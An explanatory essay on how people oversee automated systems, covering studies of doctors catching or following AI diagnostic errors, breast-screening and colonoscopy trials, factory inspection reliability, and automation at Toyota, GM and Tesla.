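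Some of the remedies are simple. The order screen could show the total number of pills beside the dose, so that a doctor who meant to order one pill would see 39. The software could also block a dose many times the normal maximum until a second person had entered it separately, and keep ordinary warnings for smaller excesses. Because the limit would be so high, it would rarely interrupt staff, and they would have less reason to dismiss it out of habit. Neither change would help with a dose that is wrong but plausible, such as twice the right amount for a small child.

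Wachter also wants nurses to feel free to stop and ask. The nurse at UCSF noticed the problem but didn't ask about it because she did not want to look foolish on an unfamiliar ward. A hospital could expect nurses to call the pharmacy about any dose that looks strange, so that they would not need courage to call.

In 2015, he cited Boeing as a model for better software because its engineers had sat behind pilots for thousands of hours, watching them test the 777's cockpit. The 737 MAX crashes later showed that such tests can be misleading if they leave out the alarms that accompany a real failure. A realistic test of an order screen would include a doctor with a full list of patients, a pharmacist on the phone and constant unimportant warnings.

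## Doctors reviewing an AI's diagnosis

The alerts at UCSF compared a dose with a fixed limit. Newer medical software proposes a diagnosis, which a doctor accepts or rejects. Hospitals expect the doctor to catch the software's mistakes. Researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice to test whether they catch it.

### When the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

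| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Systems in clinical use are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so these figures are a poor guide to how often AI misleads radiologists in practice.

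*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar test that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran with a chatbot in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

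The physicians with the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Statistical adjustment widened the gap to 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Those with the altered recommendations also put the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the errors did no harm there, the loss in the other three cases was twice as large:

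14 ÷ (3/6) = 28 points

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among physicians who read the advice.

An AI can also mislead a doctor by missing something. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases, once with AI prompts and once without. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the comparison is fairly direct because the same people read the same images both ways.

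Language models can leave out a dangerous finding when they are asked about a different one. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models written radiology cases that contained both a lung nodule and something more dangerous, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models mentioned the more dangerous finding in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, but nearly always when asked to report everything significant. If the finding was omitted, a doctor who read only the nodule report would have no hint that anything was missing. In a smaller test of 24 cases, a separate AI with an open-ended instruction caught every omitted finding.

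### Bad advice from machines and from colleagues

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu have objected that the effect Qazi and colleagues measured may be the harm that any wrong information causes, rather than automation bias. A doctor who receives a false laboratory result will also reason worse.

The trial in Pakistan cannot show whether doctors are more likely to follow wrong advice when it comes from an AI, because both groups knew that the advice came from ChatGPT. To test this, researchers would need a group that received the same wrong advice from a supposed human colleague. If doctors followed it just as often, the AI source would have no special influence. Another group with no advice would show whether doctors perform worse with wrong advice than with none.

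In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians reviewed chest X-rays with accurate or inaccurate advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and physicians from internal and emergency medicine did about 38% better. The supposed source made no significant difference in either group. In a follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, however, physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI. All of the advice in that study was correct, so it provides little evidence about whether physicians follow an AI's mistakes.

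*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Incorrect AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI advice.

The objection therefore seems largely right about the cause. That doesn't make the doctor a better check, since a patient misdiagnosed on an AI's advice is no better off if the same advice from a colleague would also have misled the doctor. But the cause does affect the choice of remedy. Warning doctors about machines is unlikely to help much if they have trouble judging advice from anyone. Hospitals also have more control over software than over conversation. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post by the researchers behind the X-ray study, points out that nobody can regulate the advice physicians give one another, but designers can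 change how an AI presents its advice.

### Forming a view first

A popular proposal is to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In theory, they can then compare the two and are less likely to adopt the AI's diagnosis without thinking.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested human oversight of a diagnostic AI that gradually broke down. Their 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's answer first. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last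 ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, which was a further sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's did no better overall than the others, and in the last block they did worse, at 52% compared with 65%. Their initial answers stayed about as accurate as before, so their accuracy fell because they changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's.

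The last block measures the miss rate directly because there were only two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one, so every correct answer was a caught error. Participants missed 42% of the errors, while random guessing would have missed about half.

Few participants realised that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned it without prompting, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own answers began to fall sooner, and the researchers tentatively suggest that people who disagreed with a supposedly excellent system doubted themselves. Such a rapid and complete breakdown would be unusual in a hospital. A subtler one would probably be harder to notice, although hospital doctors would also have other information about the patient.

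Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders, doctor first and AI first, with an AI that was usually right. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. After the doctor and the AI had each analysed a case, the AI listed their points of agreement and disagreement and criticised each proposed diagnosis.

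| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then consulted the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians who used the AI scored clearly higher than those who used ordinary sources, whether they saw its analysis before or after giving their own answer. The overall 3-point difference between these two AI groups could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). In the group that answered first, the AI's input raised the score for these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

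Forming a view first did not protect doctors when the AI was wrong, and may have reduced the benefit when it was right. The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases where the AI went first, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses only 3% of the time. When it had seen the doctor's answers, the figure was 48%, despite instructions to disregard them. An AI influenced by a doctor's diagnoses is a weak check on them. Hospitals can avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

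Asking doctors to answer first may still be worthwhile for other reasons. It gives them practice, and it leaves a record of how well they do without help.

### Nudges, explanations and feedback

A *nudge* is a small change in how a choice is presented that makes some decisions more likely without forbidding others. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. The nudges, shown to half of the physicians, were ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating with a traffic light for each recommendation. This half's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other half's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

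This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, but the physicians received more than the word "nudge" suggests. The traffic light showed the average rating from three language models of different families, so it was a second check by other machines. The researchers had also planted the errors themselves. Other models may spot planted errors easily but make many of the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, in which case the light would stay green when doctors most needed a warning. The benefit could therefore be smaller in practice. The trial also doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

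*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields and found that adding explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction, and that they can change when the input changes slightly. A persuasive explanation can therefore raise trust in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one.

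Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether they had been right. Explanations tended to go with better joint results when participants got this feedback, and with worse ones when they didn't. This is plausible, because people can learn which explanations to trust only if they see how the cases turn out. But none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the pattern.

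Doctors often learn the true diagnosis late or not at all. Hospitals could give them quicker feedback by testing them on old cases with known outcomes, much as airports test screeners with planted weapons. Training that only describes AI's weaknesses may be less effective. The physicians in Pakistan had completed such a course and still followed bad advice, although the trial had no untrained group to show whether the course had helped.

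### When a doctor and an AI do better together

Vaccaro and colleagues compared teams of a person and an AI with the person alone, and with whichever of the two did better alone. They used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference in performance divided by the standard deviation. On average, teams did better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (*g* = −0.23).

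The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

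A little algebra shows what a reviewer has to achieve. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Then

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and the team beats the AI only if

*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

Reviewers can introduce errors by overruling correct answers, and a count of missed errors leaves these out. To improve on a 90% accurate AI, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one. For a 99% accurate AI, the ratio must exceed 99. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants 81%. The participants must have overruled nearly 10% of the AI's correct answers if they corrected none of its errors, and more if they corrected some.

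The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2023 or earlier. AI has improved a lot since then, so the doctor is now more likely to be worse at diagnosis than the AI.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI diagnoses 80% of hard cases correctly, and the physician who reviews its answers would get 40% right alone. Suppose that the two make their mistakes independently. The chance that only the AI is right is

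0.8 × 0.6 = 48%

and the chance that only the physician is right is

0.2 × 0.4 = 8%

When a doctor and the AI disagree and one of them is right, the AI is right six times in seven. A doctor who overruled the AI every time they disagreed would make the results much worse.

Weaker diagnosticians can still contribute if they check something other than the final answer. One physician in the trial by Everett and colleagues noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold. The physician needed only the patient's record to notice this. A doctor at the bedside can also discover errors in the record that no analysis of it would reveal. When doctor and AI disagree, another test may settle the question without either deferring to the other.

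How the doctor and the AI exchange information matters too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians ordinary access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez, their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and attribute their better result to the structured comparison of the two analyses. That is plausible, but they had no group using plain GPT-4. Their participants also had more experience with such tools. Only 8% had never tried generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

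It is hard for an individual doctor to notice that a system performs poorly overall. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays later found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A hospital can detect such a failure by comparing an AI's output with what later happens to patients, without relying on any one doctor's suspicion.

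### Dividing the work in breast screening

The best evidence for combining doctors and AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI scored every examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

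| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez summarises. That analysis also found that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This range excludes the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit, but it doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

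The higher sensitivity needs careful reading. One can nearly reproduce it from the first two rows:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74.0%

Almost all of the improvement comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may have saved some women from more serious disease, but others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

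Even so, the radiologists did 44% less reading, with no sign of an increase in missed dangerous cancers. The division of work helps explain this. The AI directed the second radiologist to the examinations most likely to contain cancer. A radiologist could check a marked area by looking at it, rather than having to decide whether to believe a finished diagnosis.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the AI concentrated the cancers. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations in MASAI went to a single reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of cancers found at screening. If five women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find, and the same proportions hold, then

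- among examinations with the top score, about 44 in 1,000 contain cancer
- among the rest, about 0.7 in 1,000 do.

The second radiologist reads examinations in which cancer is about 60 times as common, which should also weaken the prevalence effect. The other examinations have a single reader, cancer is extremely rare in them, and the AI has already found little cause for concern. The earlier experiments suggest that people miss more under such conditions, so it is reassuring that interval cancers did not increase.

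Another arrangement keeps the AI and the radiologists apart until each has reached a conclusion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial of this arrangement, ScreenTrustCAD. Radiologists did not see the AI's result, and examinations that the AI scored above a set level were discussed at a meeting even if no radiologist had flagged them. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than two radiologists alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). The nurses' double-checks usually lacked this kind of independence, which is easier to arrange with software because a program can withhold its answer.

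### Skill after using AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible adenomas on the video as the doctor works. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI, compared with 40.4% without it.

In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors who have become used to AI perform without it. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

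This fits Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without use, but three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose so much skill. They may instead have become less watchful because they expected the AI's marks. The fall might also have nothing to do with AI. The researchers did not assign procedures at random, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones, and other conditions at the centres may have changed. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but unmeasured differences could still explain it. The study also cannot show whether the fall lasts or occurs in other specialties.

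Even if the whole fall was real, patients could gain overall. Suppose that AI adds 14.4 points when it is on, as in the randomised trial, and that its use costs 6.0 points when it is off. A clinic would then break even if it used AI for a share *p* of its procedures such that

14.4*p* = 6.0(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≈ 29%. The two figures come from different groups of doctors with different starting rates, so this is only a rough guide. Above that share, the clinic would find adenomas in more patients overall, but those examined while the system was off would be worse off than before the clinic bought it.

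Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well doctors perform without AI. For colonoscopy, a clinic could switch off the AI's marks for a random sample of procedures. That would show whether unaided detection recovers with practice, though some of those patients might miss out on the benefit of the AI.

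## Factory inspection and the attempt to automate everything

Inspecting parts in a factory is like reading mammograms, because most items are fine and someone has to find the few that are not. Factory inspection is easier to study, since experimenters can collect parts with known defects and give the same ones to many inspectors.

### How much inspectors miss

*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) reports error rates of 20% to 30% for most inspection tasks, a figure taken from research published in 1975. For very simple accept-or-reject tasks, the rate can be as low as one in 1,000. In one common test for surface cracks, inspectors look for dye that has seeped in, and they find only about half of the cracks.

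Inspectors usually miss defects more often than they reject good parts, but an employer who fears misses can reverse this. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015), 82 inspectors from the American nuclear weapons industry examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. Their catch rate was not much better than the industry average of about 80%, and it came with an unusually high scrap rate. If 1% of parts were defective, inspectors with these error rates would reject about 41 good parts for every defective one they caught.

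This is hard to solve by hiring better inspectors. Ann Speed's team at Sandia National Laboratories in the US looked for tests that would predict which airport screeners find the most threats. The team collected data from more than 1,000 screeners and tried measures of eyesight, intelligence and spatial reasoning. No test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

Colin Drury, who spent much of his career studying inspection, divided the task into searching for a flaw and deciding whether it matters. In a simple version of his model,

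share of defects caught = (1 − *e*^(−*t*/*τ*)) × *q*

where *t* is the time spent on each item, *τ* is the average time needed to find a flaw, and *q* is the chance that the inspector rejects the item after finding it. Suppose *τ* is 5 seconds and *q* is 90%.

| Time per item | Defects caught |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 57% |
| 10 seconds | 78% |
| 20 seconds | 88% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

Doubling inspection time from 5 to 10 seconds helps a lot, but doubling it again helps much less. Experiments with inspectors who used microscopes also suggest that time has a limited effect, since a sixfold change in speed changed accuracy by less than a factor of two. Extra time adds to wages, and it also leads inspectors to find more harmless marks and reject more good items. See and colleagues report that the search-and-decision model predicted both hits and false alarms well in nearly all of 11 data sets.

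A more complicated product takes longer to search. If *τ* doubles to 10 seconds, an inspector with 10 seconds per item catches 57% of the defects instead of 78%. Douglas Harris, an American psychologist, reported in *Effect of Equipment Complexity on Inspection Performance* (1966) that inspectors found a smaller share of the defects in more complex electronic equipment. In *Effect of Defect Rate on Inspection Accuracy* (1968), he found that inspectors also caught a smaller share when defects were rarer, an early industrial example of the prevalence effect.

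### Why adding inspectors disappoints

If a factory's inspector misses 10% of defects, adding a second, equally accurate inspector would cut the misses to 1% only if their errors were independent. They rarely are, as with the nurses who checked drugs in pairs. The inspectors usually have the same training, lighting and magnifying glass, and each knows that the other is there.

The most widely used formulas for this problem come from the nuclear industry. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) defines five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. The formulas use *k*, the chance that the second person would fail when working independently, to calculate the chance that they fail once the first person has failed. The table applies the formulas to two checkers, each with a miss rate of 0.1.

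| Dependence | Formula | Second checker's miss rate after a first miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

With high dependence, the second checker misses

(1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55

of the defects that the first one missed, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055. The second inspector costs as much as the first but removes only 45 more defects out of every 1,000. A third, equally dependent on the second, would reduce the number left from 55 to about 30. In the earlier example of two reviewers who each miss 20% of 1,000 errors, high dependence would leave 120 errors, compared with 40 if they were independent.

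These results look more precise than they are. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the formulas are all weighted averages,

*a* + (1 − *a*)*k*

with the weight *a* set at 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The handbook gives no documented technical basis for those weights. It recommended that analysts revise them as data became available, but they have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

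Yang and Park estimated *a* from the mistakes of students operating a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ran from 20% to 100%, and three were near the "high" value of 50%. But each estimate came from at most 16 students, and each listed pair had failed together only once or twice. Leaving out pairs that never failed together would make dependence look stronger. The same student also performed both actions, so the results provide little evidence of how one inspector affects another. The formulas are best used to show how much a benefit depends on independence, since nobody knows which row of the table describes a particular factory.

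Even independent inspectors create a difficulty, because their false alarms add up. Suppose a factory scraps any part that either of two inspectors rejects, and both are as accurate as those in See's experiment. They would miss only 2.25% of the defects but reject

1 − 0.65² ≈ 58%

of the good parts. If the factory scrapped only parts that both rejected, false rejections would fall to about 12%, but the pair would catch 72% of the defects, fewer than one inspector alone. See also tested whether inspectors could use their own confidence to decide which parts needed another look. This neither improved accuracy much nor used inspectors' time well.

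### Deming's case against mass inspection

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese managers after the Second World War, thought companies were wrong to rely on inspection to ensure quality. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), he argued that inspecting every item comes too late, because the factory has already paid to make the defective ones. He also warned that two people inspecting the same work can be less reliable than one, since each relies on the other.

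Deming did not want to abolish inspection. He proposed a simple rule for incoming parts, based on the cost *k*₁ of inspecting a part and the cost *k*₂ of letting a defective one into the product. When the share of defective parts is reliably below

*k*₁ / *k*₂

it is cheaper to inspect none of them, and when it is reliably above, it is cheaper to inspect them all. If inspection costs 50 cents and a defective part causes $500 of damage, the dividing line is one in 1,000. An inspector who catches only 80% of defects would move it to one in 800. Deming also accepted that some products, such as complicated integrated circuits, inevitably include bad ones that the manufacturer has to sort out.

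He proposed improving the process that makes the parts instead, using measurements to detect when it changes. See and colleagues explain why this works better than looking for defects once they are as rare as one in a million. A hypothetical example shows how large the advantage can be.

Suppose a machine cuts rods whose lengths follow a bell curve, and a rod is defective if its length is more than five standard deviations from the target. Fewer than one rod in a million is defective. If the machine drifts by one standard deviation, defects become about 55 times as common but still affect only one rod in about 32,000. An inspector would probably examine thousands of rods without noticing the change. But the average length of 25 rods would now be about five standard errors from the target, and a control chart that raises an alarm at three standard errors would catch the drift about 98% of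 the time.

This method depends on measurement, so it can reveal a worn cutting tool but not a worker who forgets a screw once a month. Deming also supported his broader argument mainly with logic and the experience of companies he had advised, so it is hard to say how much of their improvement came from reducing inspection.

### Machines that stop and parts that fit only one way

Toyota's approach deals with some of the mistakes that control charts miss. It goes back to Sakichi Toyoda's automatic loom of the 1920s, which stopped when a thread broke. An ordinary loom would have gone on weaving defective cloth until someone noticed. In *Toyota Production System* (1988), Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who did most to develop the company's methods, describes how Toyota extended the idea to its car factories. Machines stop when something abnormal happens, and workers can stop the assembly line.

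If a machine stops itself when a fault occurs, nobody has to watch it for rare faults, so one worker can look after many machines. This is close to Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously and shut down where stopping costs little. Stopping is expensive at first, because one fault can halt a whole line. Toyota accepted the expense because each stop gave workers a reason to find and remove the cause of the fault.

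Shigeo Shingo, an engineer who worked with Toyota and other Japanese manufacturers, promoted *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing. One of his best-known examples is a switch with two springs, which workers sometimes forgot to insert. He had them take two springs from the bin and put them on a dish before starting each switch. A spring left on the dish showed that the worker had forgotten to insert it. Other devices prevent a mistake altogether, such as a fixture with a pin that blocks a part placed the wrong way round.

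Such a device works as well at the end of a shift as at the start, and it handles a defect that occurs once a year as reliably as a common one. But like a planted test error, it covers only mistakes that someone has foreseen. It can also break, or workers may remove it if it slows them down.

The best-known evidence for Toyota's whole system comes from a factory in Fremont, California. GM closed its plant there in 1982 and reopened it with Toyota in 1984 as NUMMI, a joint venture that Toyota managed. Most of NUMMI's workers had worked at the old plant. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos compared NUMMI with two other factories.

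| Factory | Assembly hours per car | Assembly defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| GM, Framingham, 1986 | 31 | 130 |
| Toyota, Takaoka, 1986 | 16 | 45 |
| NUMMI, Fremont, 1987 | 19 | 45 |

The NUMMI comparison makes it hard to blame American workers for GM's poor quality. But it can't isolate which of Toyota's methods made the difference, because NUMMI also had new managers, new suppliers and a car that Toyota had designed. The evidence for mistake-proofing alone is mostly case reports by its advocates. Still, the claim that a pin physically blocks a wrong part needs less statistical support than a claim about human attention, since an engineer can test it by trying to insert the part.

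In 2014, Bloomberg reported that Toyota had brought back manual work in some Japanese factories, including for forging crankshafts, so that workers would understand the process well enough to improve the machines. Toyota said that what the workers learned had helped it cut crankshaft scrap by 10%.

### General Motors in the 1980s

While NUMMI was starting up with little advanced automation, GM was spending heavily on robots elsewhere. Roger Smith, who ran the company from 1981 to 1990, hoped the robots would help GM overtake its Japanese competitors. The showpiece was an assembly plant on the border of Detroit and Hamtramck, which opened in 1985 with about 260 robots.

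The robots did not work reliably together. *When GM's Robots Ran Amok*, a 1991 article in The Economist, describes robots that smashed cars, sprayed paint everywhere and fitted the wrong parts. The line stopped for hours while technicians looked for software faults. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 1986 that the plant was building about half of the planned 60 cars an hour and GM was sending some cars to an old Cadillac plant for repainting.

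GM's managers described many of the difficulties as normal for a new plant. They were partly right, since welding and painting robots later became standard throughout the industry. But GM had installed many unproven machines at once, so a fault in one could stop many others. F. Alan Smith, the company's head of finance, told fellow executives in 1986 that GM's planned investment over the next few years would be enough to buy both Toyota and Nissan.

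Womack and colleagues concluded from their survey of car factories that plants which automated before improving how they organised work tended to add about as many technicians and support staff as the assembly workers they removed.

### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla bought the Fremont factory in 2010, after NUMMI closed. For its first mass-market car, the Model 3, it planned a highly automated production system that would make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017. Tesla had forecast more than 1,500 cars for the third quarter of that year but made 260.

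One bottleneck was the production of battery modules at Tesla's Nevada factory. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that a contractor had failed to make part of the automated line work and that Tesla had to rewrite its software. Workers did some of the assembly by hand in the meantime. In Fremont, a complicated network of conveyor belts was supposed to carry parts to the line. Musk told CBS in April 2018 that it had not worked and that Tesla had removed it.

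Another robot had trouble picking up fluffy fibreglass mats and placing them on the battery packs. Engineers spent a long time trying to fix the robot before anyone found that the mats were unnecessary. According to Musk, the battery team thought the mats were there to reduce noise, while the noise team thought they were for fire protection. Tesla tested a car with and without them and found no difference in the noise. A person could have placed the mats easily, and the useless step might then have continued for years, but automating it was an expensive way to discover that the cars did not need it.

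Musk wrote on Twitter in April 2018 that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake", and took the blame. In its letter to shareholders the next month, Tesla said it had temporarily replaced some automation with manual or partly manual work, but still intended to automate those steps fully eventually. Musk told staff that Tesla would hire about 400 people a week for several weeks. In June, Tesla added an assembly line with much less automation in a large tent beside the factory. It made 5,031 Model 3s in the last week of that month, six months behind schedule.

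Robots continued to do most of the body welding, where the parts are rigid and arrive in the same position each time. Final assembly is harder to automate because it involves cables, seals and trim, which bend and vary. Max Warburton, a car industry analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, argued in 2018 that robots can tighten every bolt to the same torque but do not detect a crooked thread or a damaged seal. Assembly workers check parts as they handle them. Unless a company adds sensors, it loses these informal checks when it automates the work, as UCSF did with its pill-packing robot.

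### Inspection by camera

Many factories now use cameras and software to inspect parts. Early systems had mixed results. In 1983, Drury and Murray Sinclair compared people with an automated system for finding flaws in metal bearing rollers, and See and colleagues report that neither was effective alone. Cameras do not get tired, and their software applies the same threshold all day. By 2017, cameras had improved the inspection of flat components at one American weapons plant, but engineers there did not yet trust them to inspect three-dimensional ones.

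Software has improved greatly since then, although benchmark results can be a poor guide to performance in a factory. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test because the best programs had nearly reached the top score on an older one. The new images included transparent and overlapping objects and changes in lighting. Programs that had scored above 90% for locating defects on older tests averaged below 60% on these images. Later programs may do better, but a factory still has to test a system with its own parts and lighting.

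Quality Digest, a trade magazine, argues for keeping expert inspectors because the same mark can be harmless on one product and a defect on another. That is plausible, though the benefit depends on which parts the experts see. Suppose a camera flags 98% of defective parts, and an inspector who reviews only the flagged parts wrongly clears 10% of the defective ones. The two together catch

0.98 × 0.9 ≈ 88%

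which is fewer than the camera alone. The inspector can rescue good parts from the scrap bin but has no chance to find the defects that the camera missed. To find those, and to learn how common they are, the factory also has to give inspectors a random sample of the parts that passed.

### What a 96% success rate means

The newest factory robots use AI to handle parts that are not always in the same place. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning camera images and instructions into robot movements. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time.

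This is a large advance on what robots could do a few months earlier. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the previous model's results, including 68% for picking things up from a table and 36% for screwing in a light bulb. Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. However, the Chinese news report *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts or the speed of the line. If there were 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 90% to 99%.

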